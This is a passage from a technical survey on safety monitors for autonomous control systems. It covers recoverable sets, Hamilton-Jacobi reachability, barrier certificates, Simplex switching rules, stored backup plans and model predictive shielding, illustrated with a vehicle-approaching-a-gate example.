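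Splitting the option at 9 m helps if the second option has a stricter initiation set. Otherwise the vehicle still passes through the same states. For example, the second option could require a lock to be holding the gate open. If the lock has engaged by the time the vehicle reaches 9 m, the vehicle continues at full acceleration and loses no time. If not, it brakes and stops at the gate. A real system would have to decide somewhat earlier to allow for delays. This design needs a lock and a reliable signal from it, and the extra option adds to the planner's computation.

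The designer can instead keep the option whole and prove that the committed part is safe. For the gate, the designer has to show that it can never close in less than 1.76 seconds, even if its motor or hinges fail. The vehicle loses no time, but the proof depends on equipment outside the vehicle, and someone has to redo it if a maintenance crew fits a faster motor.

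## Computing recoverable sets in advance

The checks on the gate option use a recoverable set that follows from one formula, v²/2 ≤ d. Few systems have such a formula, so engineers usually compute the set before the system runs, using a model of how it moves. If the model has finitely many states, a short algorithm finds the set exactly. Continuous systems need a fine grid, a geometric calculation or a mathematical certificate. These methods differ in how large a system they can handle and how much of the true set they find.

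### Deleting states with no safe action

The algorithm starts with the constraint set K and works in rounds. In each round, it deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to another remaining state:

W₀ = K

Wᵢ₊₁ = {x in Wᵢ : some action keeps every possible successor of x in Wᵢ}

Disturbances can give one action several possible successor states, and the action has to be safe for all of them. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) calls the step that finds the states that have such an action the controllable predecessor operator.

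Consider a simplified vehicle on a track of ten cells. Its distance to the gate is p cells and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the vehicle then moves by the new speed. The constraint is that p stays at least 1. These are the states that remain:

| Speed | Constraint set | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
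| 0 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 1 |
| 1 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 1 |
| 2 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 2 | p ≥ 2 |
| 3 | p ≥ 1 | p ≥ 3 | p ≥ 4 |

At speed 3 with 3 cells left, braking takes the vehicle to speed 2 with 1 cell left. That resulting state violates nothing, so the first round keeps the state at speed 3. But the same round deletes the state at speed 2 with 1 cell left, because even a braking vehicle would then move into the gate. The second round deletes the state at speed 3 with 3 cells left, because it no longer has a safe action. The third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

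The algorithm always stops if K is finite, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. The remaining states form the viability kernel. Each has an action that keeps the system in the kernel, so the controller can keep it there forever. From a deleted state, the worst disturbances can force a violation whatever the controller does. *GenSys* (2021) proves, for a more general version of the algorithm, that the states left after i rounds are exactly those from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps.

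The algorithm also provides a switching rule, because it identifies the safe actions in each state. At speed 2 with 5 cells left, the vehicle may brake or hold its speed, but accelerating would take it to speed 3 with only 2 cells left.

To find the recoverable set of a particular fallback, the designer allows only the action the fallback would choose. A state then stays in the set only if all its successors under that action also stay. Suppose the fallback brakes only on every second step, for passenger comfort. The state needs one extra bit to record whether the next step is a braking step. If the fallback takes over on a braking step, it needs 3 cells at speed 2 and 7 cells at speed 3, compared with 2 and 4 in the viability kernel. If it takes over on a non-braking step, it needs 5 and 10.

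A simple program that rechecks every state in every round can take time proportional to the square of the number of states, because a round may delete only one. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a faster version that keeps a queue of states to delete and a counter for each state. Here, the counter holds the number of actions that are still safe in that state. When the program deletes a state, it rules out every action that might lead there and lowers those actions' counters. A state whose counter reaches zero joins the queue. The program handles each possible transition once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound for computing the complementary set, from which an opponent can force the system into a bad state.

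Disturbances can change the result completely. If the vehicle's brakes may fail on any step, leaving its speed unchanged, the first round deletes the state at speed 1 with 1 cell left, the second deletes the one with 2 cells left, and so on. After ten rounds, the only remaining states are those in which the vehicle is stationary. On a track of unlimited length, the algorithm would never finish, which is why *GenSys*, a tool for infinite state spaces, guarantees a correct answer only if the algorithm stops.

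### Arriving in an abort state

The deletion algorithm finds states from which the system can stay safe, whether or not it ever reaches a place to wait. A drone over floodwater can hover forever in a model that leaves out its battery, so it belongs to the viability kernel even if it cannot reach dry ground. If the fallback has to end in an abort state, the designer needs the reach-avoid version of the algorithm, which starts with the set A of abort states and adds to it:

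R₀ = A

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ together with {x in K : some action takes x into Rᵢ for certain}

On the ten-cell track, A contains every state in which the vehicle is stopped at p ≥ 1. The first round adds speed 1 with p ≥ 1, the second adds speed 2 with p ≥ 2, and the third adds speed 3 with p ≥ 4. The vehicle needs n steps to stop from a state added in round n. The result matches the viability kernel because a vehicle facing a gate can stay safe forever only by stopping.

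If the computation is stopped early, even after one round, every state in the reach-avoid sets has a proven way to reach an abort state, because the algorithm adds only such states. The deletion algorithm starts with too many states and removes the unsafe ones, so stopping it early can leave some of them in the set. After one round, its set still contains the state at speed 3 with 3 cells left, from which a crash is certain.

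### Allowing a small chance of failure

When brakes can fail on any step, no moving state is recoverable with certainty, but some are much safer than others. If the designer knows the failure probabilities, the algorithm can store a number for each state instead of keeping or deleting it. Let Sᵢ(x) be the highest probability of staying in K for i more steps. It starts at 1 for every state in K and is always 0 outside K. For states in K,

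Sᵢ₊₁(x) = max over actions u of Σ Pr(x′ | x, u) × Sᵢ(x′).

The values settle towards the probability of staying safe forever, and the designer keeps every state where this probability is high enough.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail on 10% of steps, independently. At speed 1 with 1 cell left, it stops safely with probability 0.9. With 2 cells left, it can still stop after one failure, which raises the probability to 0.99. If the required probability is 0.95, the minimum distances at speeds 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 7 cells. If it is 0.99, they are 2, 6 and 10 cells.

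This probability applies when the fallback takes over. At speed 2 with 4 cells left, the vehicle meets the 95% requirement, but if the brakes fail on the next step, it has 2 cells left and an 81% chance of stopping.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods that override unsafe commands, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) distinguish a limit on the probability of ever failing from a limit on the probability of failing at each time step, under which the total risk can keep growing. They consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures may be acceptable. They are more cautious about cars, because a system can fail every time in some rare condition and still meet its overall limit. For example, if ice were present in 1% of aborts and made all of them fail, a system that never failed otherwise would still succeed 99% of the time.

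### Dividing continuous states into cells

Real vehicles have continuous positions and speeds. To apply the deletion algorithm to them, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and treat each cell as one state. The model includes a transition from one cell to another if any point in the first could reach any point in the second during a time step. A cell counts as safe only if all of it lies within the constraint set.

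The resulting controller works for the continuous system when it samples the state, but the designer must separately ensure that the system stays safe between samples. The algorithm is also conservative, because it treats every point in a cell as if it could be the worst one.

This can leave the algorithm with no recoverable states even when some exist. Suppose the gate vehicle uses cells 1 m long and 1 m/s wide, and each command lasts one second. A vehicle moving at up to 1 m/s can brake to a stop within that time. But its new state belongs to a cell that also contains speeds up to 1 m/s, so the algorithm has to treat the vehicle as if it may still be moving. The algorithm deletes the cells next to the gate first, and eventually the entire grid.

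Adding separate cells for a vehicle at rest fixes the problem. The algorithm then accepts speeds between 3 and 4 m/s at distances of 10 m or more, although a vehicle needs only 8 m to stop from 4 m/s and 4.5 m from 3 m/s. Smaller cells would reduce the difference, but halving their length and width quadruples their number.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives another example, an oscillator moving around an obstacle, in which safe strategies exist but none can be found using the original cells. Finer cells could help, but the paper instead changes the coordinates so that the cells fit the motion better.

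Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues reduce the number of small cells by starting with large ones. If a large cell seems unsafe, their algorithm examines that region with smaller cells and shorter time steps before deleting anything. It therefore finds every state it would have found using only the finest grid, without computing that grid's transitions everywhere.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability describes the recoverable set with a continuous function instead of a list of cells. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents reachability as a game between a controller that steers the system away from a dangerous set and a disturbance that pushes it toward that set.

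The designer first chooses a function ℓ(x) that is positive outside the dangerous set and zero or negative inside it. For the gate vehicle, ℓ can be the distance d, which becomes negative if the vehicle passes through the gate. Let time run from a negative value t up to 0. The value function V(t, x) is the lowest ℓ that occurs during this period if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. It satisfies

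∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(0, x) = ℓ(x),

H = max over commands a, min over disturbances b, of ∇V · f(x, a, b).

Here f is the system's rate of change and ∇V contains the slope of V in each state variable, so H is the rate at which V changes along the path when both sides choose optimally. A computer solves the equation backwards from time 0. Because of the minimum with 0, V can only fall as the period grows longer, so it reflects a collision at any time in the period rather than only at the final moment.

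For the gate vehicle, once the period is long enough for it to stop, the solution at non-negative speeds is

V = d − v²/2.

V = d − v²/2 is the distance that would remain in front of the vehicle after full braking. At 4 m/s with 10 m left, V is 2 m. The partial derivatives of V are 1 in distance and −v in speed, and the distance shrinks at rate v, so V changes at the rate −v − va. The best command is full braking, a = −1, which makes this rate zero. The equation therefore gives both the recoverable set, where V is at least 0, and the fallback. With the slope from the earlier example, which can weaken braking to 0.9 m/s², the solution becomes d − v²/1.8, and the vehicle needs 8.9 m to stop from 4 m/s.

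The method requires the designer to supply the equations of motion, the limits on commands and disturbances, and the dangerous set. The equations can be nonlinear, and the recoverable set can have any shape. Replacing the best command with the fallback's command in the computation gives the recoverable set of that fallback.

In theory, the answer is exact for the model. It can still be pessimistic about the real world, because the model allows the disturbance to respond instantly to each command. Bansal and colleagues justify this by noting that one of the possible disturbances happens to be the worst one, even if nothing is reacting to the controller. In practice, the computer stores V at the points of a grid, so the answer is an approximation that improves as the points get closer together.

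### Straight-edged sets for linear systems

If the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, a computer can store a whole set as a few linear inequalities. The gate vehicle has this form. Suppose it chooses an acceleration once a second and may reverse. Starting from the constraint d ≥ 0, the first round of the deletion algorithm asks whether the vehicle can still satisfy it one second later. Under full braking the vehicle advances by v − ½ metres, so the new condition is d ≥ v − ½. The second round adds d ≥ 2v − 2, the third adds d ≥ 3v − 4.5, and round k adds

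d ≥ kv − k²/2.

Each of these lines touches the true boundary, d = v²/2, at speed k. If the vehicle's speed never exceeds 6 m/s, the seventh line excludes nothing new, so the algorithm stops with seven inequalities that describe the whole set.

Between the points of contact, the set is slightly too large. At 3.5 m/s, it includes a distance of 6 m from the gate, but the vehicle needs 6.125 m to stop. The vehicle would cross the gate line by 12.5 cm and reverse back to it by the next check, so a model that checks the position only once a second would not detect the collision. The designer can prevent this by placing the gate slightly closer in the model.

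*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) covers continuous-time systems with disturbances. It defines a set of states from which every possible input eventually leads into a target. If the target is a collision, these are the inevitable collision states. A safe approximation of this set must contain all of these states, while a safe approximation of the recoverable set must contain only recoverable states.

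These calculations avoid a grid, but *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) points out that the more scalable methods require linear or affine dynamics (linear plus a constant). For a nonlinear system, the designer has to use a linear approximation and treat its error as an additional disturbance.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A designer can also prove that a set is recoverable without calculating where the system goes. The proof uses a function that assigns a height to every state. If the height never rises while the fallback runs, the system stays at or below its starting height. If no state at or below that height is unsafe, all of those states belong to the fallback's recoverable set.

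A Lyapunov function is a height function of this type with its lowest point at the state where the fallback settles. Engineers normally use one to show that a controller is stable, and as Hobbs and colleagues note, a controller keeps the system inside any region that is stable under it. The earliest method for computing Simplex switching conditions used Lyapunov functions. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues describe this method as efficient but applicable only to linear systems with linear fallbacks.

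Suppose the gate vehicle's fallback steers it to rest at a point 8 m before the gate. Let z be the distance it has travelled past that point, and let the fallback's acceleration be −0.1z − 0.2v. The function

L = 0.1z² + v²

changes at the rate −0.4v², so it never increases. The region where L ≤ 6.4 is an ellipse that just touches the gate, and the required acceleration stays below 1 m/s² everywhere inside it. This proves that the fallback is safe throughout the ellipse. But at the point 8 m from the gate, the ellipse includes speeds only up to 2.5 m/s, compared with 4 m/s for full braking. Part of the difference comes from the gentler fallback and part from the shape, because an ellipse can't follow the true boundary closely.

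Barrier certificates allow other shapes because they only have to separate safe runs from unsafe states. The fallback doesn't have to settle anywhere. Yang and colleagues use a function B that meets these conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every state where the fallback may start.
- B never increases while the fallback runs, under any allowed disturbance.
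- If the system has several modes of operation, each with its own function, a change of mode never takes B from zero or below to a positive value.

A run that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. For the gate vehicle under full braking, B = v²/2 − d is a valid certificate. Braking reduces v²/2 and d at the same rate, so B stays constant, and the certificate covers the entire recoverable set.

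### Searching for a certificate

Someone still has to find B. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial B of a chosen degree. It has to check that certain expressions are never negative, which is hard to do directly, but an expression that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example,

x² − 4xy + 5y² = (x − 2y)² + y².

Finding coefficients that make every condition a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If the search succeeds, the result holds for an unlimited time. If it fails, the fallback may still be safe, because a search with higher-degree polynomials might succeed, and some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

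Rounding errors can also make the software return a false certificate. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each certificate with Z3, a program that looks for a state violating the conditions.

In the first test, a fallback had to keep the water in a tank above 0 and below 11. The certificates covered levels from about 0.04 to 10.97, which is almost all of that range. Computing them took 1.1 seconds and checking them took 0.2 seconds. But this coverage combines three modes of the fallback, and the fallback can't start in every mode at every level. At a level of 10, for example, only the mode with the pump off has a certificate, so the fallback has to start in that mode.

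Yang and colleagues' second test resembles the gate example. A car could accelerate at 1 and brake at 0.5, and had to stop by a sign at position 11.3. The software found certificates only when they moved the sign to 10 in the model, so the proof required a margin of 1.3. They also had to change some of the car's switching rules slightly to suit the software.

If the equations are not polynomials, the designer has to change them. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) replaces them with a third-order approximation. The proof then applies to the approximation, so the designer needs a separate argument about the error. Some systems allow an exact change of variables that makes the equations polynomial.

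### Turning a certificate into a switching rule

A certificate identifies the region where the fallback works, but the monitor also has to predict whether the advanced controller will leave that region before the next check. Yang and colleagues compute all the states the system could reach during one decision period. The overestimate in this calculation stays small over one short period, but they avoid the method for the recoverable set itself, which has to cover an unlimited time.

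Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace even this short prediction with a formula. Their function h has the opposite sign to B, so it is positive where the fallback can recover. The monitor estimates h at the end of the next decision period T from its current value and its rates of change, using a Taylor series:

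h + h′T + h″T²/2 + …

The monitor then subtracts an upper bound on the error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. This bound is valid only while the system stays within a stated range of conditions, so the monitor also switches if any state variable might leave that range before the next check.

For the gate vehicle, h = d − v²/2. Under full acceleration h′ = −2v and h″ = −2, and all higher rates are zero. The vehicle may therefore continue while

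d − v²/2 − 2vT − T² > 0.

Except in the borderline case of exactly zero, this condition is equivalent to the Simplex rule from the gate example, v² + 4vT + 2T² ≤ 2D. Deriving it from the certificate did not require tracing the vehicle's path.

The proof by Damare and colleagues has a gap. It uses the estimate for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, but h could dip below zero and recover before the period ends. Using the lowest value of the Taylor polynomial over the period instead would close the gap.

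The method was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels, with a standard voltage controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the monitor checked it every 3.2 milliseconds.

One test of whether the monitor switched too early replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, just below the limit of 0.4944 kV. This was about three checks, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The fallback needs some of that time to act, so the unnecessary part of the margin was shorter.

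In 100 ordinary runs of each of three configurations, the neural network never triggered a switch. Damare and colleagues then searched for small changes to its inputs that would make it fail. They tried 100,000 starting states per configuration and found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All of them led to a safety violation when the neural network ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place.

The proof assumes that the equations describe the microgrid exactly. In the configuration used for the early-switching test, voltages in the more detailed simulator differed from those given by the equations by at most 0.08%. This is small compared with the switching margin of about 0.5%, but the proof doesn't account for it. The method also didn't cover a battery that changes between charging and discharging during a run.

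### How large a system can be

Grid methods quickly become impractical as state variables are added, because each variable multiplies the number of grid points. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. At four bytes per point, the grid needs 40 gigabytes for five variables and 4 terabytes for six. These figures are consistent with the practical limit of about five variables reported for standard Hamilton-Jacobi methods in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016).

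Splitting a system into parts can get around this limit. A drone with a position and a speed along each of three axes has six state variables. If its motion along each axis is independent of the others, the designer can use three grids of 10,000 points instead of one grid of a trillion. Chen and Tomlin show how to combine such solutions without losing accuracy. Later methods also split systems whose parts share some variables, and Bansal and colleagues describe results for quadrotor models with 6 and 10 variables. If the parts influence each other too strongly for an exact split, the designer can treat the shared variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the recoverable set smaller.

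For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues also describe a formula for computing the value at a single state through an optimisation problem. A monitor needs the value only at the current state, so it can use this formula instead of a grid.

Large discrete models can be manageable if their structure is simple. In *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction* (2017), the deletion algorithm finished in 46 rounds and two and a half minutes on a road traffic network with 12 state variables, and the resulting controller needed only 0.9 megabytes. However, the number of possible control actions grows exponentially with network size, so larger networks soon become intractable.

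Certificates grow more slowly if the degree of the polynomial stays fixed. A general polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and 1,001 in ten. The microgrid certificates had between 41 and 92 terms. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier industrial application with 10 state variables and a method that can predict the motion of systems with up to 30. But predicting motion over a short period is much easier than finding a set that is safe forever, so the figures of 10 and 30 aren't comparable.

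All these methods require the constraint set in advance. The gate vehicle can use one set for every gate because its state contains the distance to the gate rather than its position on a map. A drone among unknown obstacles can't reuse a set this way. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, which computes in advance how far a vehicle can stray from its planned path. The planner can then keep at least that much clearance from each obstacle the vehicle detects. They demonstrate this with a 10-variable quadrotor model. Another option is to simulate the fallback from the current state while the system runs, which requires no precomputed set of recoverable states.

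## Checking recovery during execution with stored backup plans

A monitor can check whether an option may continue by simulating the fallback from the state that the system is about to enter, which doesn't require the whole recoverable set. The system also needs a safe plan to follow while the simulation runs, or if it shows that the fallback fails. The simplest solution is to keep the last plan that passed the test.

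### Why a short simulation is enough

Let φ(t; x) be the state that the system reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. Let K be the constraint set, A a known backup set and L the length of the simulation. State x passes the test if

φ(t; x) ∈ K for every t from 0 to L, and φ(L; x) ∈ A.

The states that pass the check form an implicit recoverable set. Nobody lists the whole set, but the monitor can test whether any given state belongs to it.

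The simulation covers only L seconds, but its result holds for all later time because a known controller can keep the system in A. A 4-second simulation from 4 m/s is enough to show that the gate vehicle comes to rest in time. A 3-second simulation would end with the vehicle still moving at 1 m/s, so the test would fail even though the fallback works. A simulation that is too short therefore makes the monitor more conservative without making it less safe.

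Hobbs and colleagues point out that a larger backup set allows shorter simulations. Suppose the designer has already proved that the vehicle can stop from any speed up to 2 m/s if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance left. The designer can then add these states to the backup set, and the simulation from 4 m/s can end after 2 seconds. Simulation also suits a drone among unknown obstacles, because the monitor only has to add each new obstacle to the simulation.

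### The algorithm and its proof

At each check, the monitor simulates a plan from the current state. The plan continues the option for one decision period, then runs the fallback until the system is in the backup set, and holds it there.

- If the plan passes, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one, and the option continues for one period.
- If the plan fails, or the simulation runs out of time, the monitor keeps the previous plan and the system carries out the next part of it.

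The proof is by induction on the checks. Suppose at one check, the monitor has a stored plan that keeps the system safe from its current state onwards. If a new plan passes, the system carries out the first period of the new plan, and the rest is safe from the state it reaches. If no new plan passes, the system carries out one more period of the old plan, and the rest is still safe. In both cases, the monitor has a safe plan at the next check. The plan never runs out, because its last part keeps the system in the backup set for as long as necessary.

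The proof assumes that a valid plan exists at the start. A vehicle at rest has one because it can stay at rest. If the monitor starts while an aircraft is diving, there may be no valid plan, and the algorithm can't create one. The proof also assumes that the system moves as the simulation predicted.

The original Simplex proof requires a fallback that works from every state in a set. Each stored backup plan has to work only from its own starting state, and the monitor tests that directly. A poor plan may cause unnecessary aborts, but it can't cause an accident as long as the test is correct.

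### The gate with half-second checks

The vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² towards the gate 18 m away, and the monitor checks the vehicle every half second. At each check, the new plan is to accelerate for another half second and then brake fully.

| Time of check | Speed | Distance covered | Predicted stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 3.0 m/s | 4.5 m | 12.25 m | pass |
| 3.5 s | 3.5 m/s | 6.125 m | 16 m | pass |
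| 4.0 s | 4.0 m/s | 8 m | 20.25 m | fail |

At 3.5 seconds, the plan passes and the monitor stores it. At 4 seconds, the new plan would need 20.25 m to stop, so the monitor rejects it. The vehicle has already carried out the first half second of the stored plan, so it follows the rest, which is full braking, and stops at 16 m, 2 m before the gate.

This assumes a latched abort. Without the latch, a new plan would pass the recovery check at 6.5 seconds, when the vehicle has slowed to 1.5 m/s, and the option would resume.

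In this example, a missed deadline leaves the vehicle only 1 m/s slower than it would have been. If the simulation for the 3-second check doesn't finish in time, the vehicle follows its stored plan, brakes for half a second, and is moving at 2.5 m/s at the next check. Under the new plan it would stop at 11.75 m, so the option continues. To avoid such interruptions, the monitor can start each simulation early, using the state it predicts for the time of the check.

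### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies this algorithm with an unverified fallback. The advanced controller proposes one command, the fallback adds a sequence of further commands, and the monitor checks the whole sequence. Both controllers can be wrong or produce no output without affecting the safety proof.

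This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It states that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: the controller never gives a command that makes recovery impossible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Few real controllers meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem shows that every unnecessary abort results from a failure of at least one of them.

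The researchers tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used an optimiser deliberately cut short so that it would make mistakes. In a run with seven robots, the fallback proposed paths that crossed, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. In a run with twelve, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7.

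However, the test that Mehmood and colleagues use for the end of a robot plan can accept states that lead to a collision. It accepts a final state if the robots' straight-line paths from there never cross. Two robots could be driving in the same direction on parallel lines 1 unit apart, with the faster one 3 units behind. Their paths never cross, but the faster robot passes the other at a distance of 1 unit, which counts as a collision. The monitor should instead check that no pair is getting closer, because once the distance between two robots moving at constant velocity is growing, it will keep growing.

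The second case study uses a condition of this kind. Groups of simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle, and the fallback consists of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance table designed for two aircraft. The initial plan is for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. The monitor accepts a new plan only if, by its end, the aircraft have nearly level wings and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. After that, the guarantee would continue only if the aircraft flew straight and level.

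With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the monitor allowed much more direct routes, with a smallest distance of 1,600 feet instead of 5,342. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe, but the monitor kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The fifteen-aircraft system has 240 state variables, far too many for a grid.

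The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight for each in every two-second decision period. Without faster code or several processors, longer plans would cause the monitor to run out of time and fall back on old plans more often.

### Checking all possible futures

A single simulation is enough only if the system has one possible future. If sensors are inaccurate or disturbances act on the system, the monitor has to compute a set that contains every state the system might reach and test the whole set. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for the seven robots, which have 28 state variables in total. The robots' equations are linear, which makes the calculation much easier than it would be for the aircraft.

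*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines analysis done in advance with a reachability computation during operation. Earlier Simplex designs fixed their switching rule before the system ran, using either control-theoretic optimisation or a reachability computation. The new method keeps elements of both approaches. On an inverted pendulum whose controller can apply only limited force, it more than doubled the size of the region that could be verified, so the advanced controller could stay in control in many states where the older rule would have required a switch.

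The paper also demonstrated the computation on ARM processors and small Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which is useful because a monitor often has to run on a cheap, isolated chip. It described this as the first real-time reachability computation for a hybrid system on embedded hardware. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with changes between modes. The doubling comes from one simple system and does not indicate how much a car or an aircraft would gain.

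### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding applies the same test to policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a monitor that simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the fallback. The learned policy acts if the simulation reaches the backup set safely, and otherwise the fallback acts. The monitor doesn't have to store a plan because the fallback policy is fixed and the model is deterministic, so rerunning the fallback from the current state reproduces the rest of the last plan.

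Bastani's main addition is a two-part fallback. One part holds the system near an equilibrium, such as a walking robot standing upright, and must be proven to do so. The other brings the system to that equilibrium and can be a learned policy, because the simulation checks each recovery before the system depends on it.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, which has to stay within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. The learned policy was trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, it was always safe without a shield, and adding the shield only reduced the distance travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the policy alone spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded policy remained safe throughout. A version without the learned recovery part was also safe, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the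 backup set. He used an approximation of the cart's equations to compute that set, so these safety results are experimental rather than proven.

Two later versions change what counts as a good recovery. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses random sampling to estimate the probability of recovery, and *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the recovery plan that earns the most reward. Both still need a description of the safe region.

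### Choosing when to switch

Model predictive shielding considers only plans that switch to the fallback after one period, so it can stop an option that would be safe to finish. Suppose a lock keeps the gate open until at least 6.1 seconds after the start. At the 4-second check, a plan to accelerate for half a second and then brake fails, because the vehicle would reach the gate at 6.9 seconds, when it may be shut. A plan to accelerate for 2 more seconds and then brake passes if the road beyond the gate is clear, because the vehicle would go through the gate at 6 seconds and stop 18 m beyond it.

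The gatekeeper algorithm finds such plans by testing many switching times, starting with the latest. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, and that gatekeeper leaves the advanced controller in charge in every state where model predictive shielding would. Gatekeeper requires more simulation, although a computer can run the simulations in parallel. The result also depends on the latest switching time tested. In the example, a search limited to one second of further acceleration would not have found a plan that goes through the gate in time, because the vehicle would have taken about 6.3 seconds to arrive.

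Kim and colleagues also compare these methods with backup control barrier functions, which change the advanced controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. The vehicle would then ease off before it had to brake, but the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, with constraints along the whole predicted recovery.

Recent versions of gatekeeper use the stored plan explicitly. In *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the system commits to the valid plan with the latest switching time. If it finds no new valid plan, it keeps following the plan it committed to previously.

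### Recursive feasibility

Model predictive control uses an optimiser to plan a sequence of commands, carries out the first command and then plans again from the new state. If the optimiser finds no plan that meets the constraints, the controller has nothing to carry out. A controller is recursively feasible if the existence of such a plan at one step ensures that one will exist at the next.

Engineers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a backup set, that is, a set where a known controller can hold the system. As in the induction step of the stored-plan proof, after the system carries out the first command, the remaining commands plus one more from the known controller form a valid plan for the next step.

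The optimiser adds a search over possible recoveries. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² can't stop before an obstacle 6 m away, but the optimiser might find a way to steer around it. A monitor that tests only braking would have aborted earlier. Bastani describes a method that uses this idea to supervise a learned policy, which may act only if the optimiser can find a safe plan from the next state. He notes that work on this method had concentrated on linear systems, where the optimisation is manageable.

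Recursive feasibility shows that a solution exists, but the optimiser still has to find it in time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) notes that for nonlinear problems the optimiser can be slow or fail without warning, and gives this as a reason to simulate candidate plans instead. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) keeps the optimiser and prepares for missed deadlines with three alternatives: the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, a still-valid part of the previous solution, or a separate trajectory that stops the car. The unfinished and previous solutions must pass a check before the car uses them, because the car may no longer be in the position they were based on.

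### Fail-safe trajectories for road vehicles

A car's recovery plan also depends on other road users. Fail-safe motion planners usually choose the intended route using the most likely movements of other vehicles, but check the emergency route against every movement considered possible. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Pek and Althoff developed a method in 2021 that uses convex optimisation to verify that the car always has a trajectory to a safe state within a finite time. This gives recursive feasibility without computing the largest possible recoverable set.

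*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) extends the approach to vehicles that the car can't see. Its planner builds a tree of possible trajectories every 0.2 seconds and keeps only those from which the car could still stop safely, whatever might be hidden ahead. If none remains, the car follows the safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

In one simulation, a car approaches the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. Its target speed is 15 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². With a 0.2-second delay before braking, it needs 25.5 m to stop from that speed, so it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within 15 m.

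A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a monitor that checked for hidden vehicles prevented the collision, but the car braked hard even when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the monitor intervened again. A new planner that accounted for the monitor's rule when choosing the speed slowed down earlier and needed no emergency braking. The emergency plan was available in both cases, so the improvement came from including the rule in planning. The test was limited to one lane and assumed that the car correctly detected everything in view.

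### How a stored plan can fail

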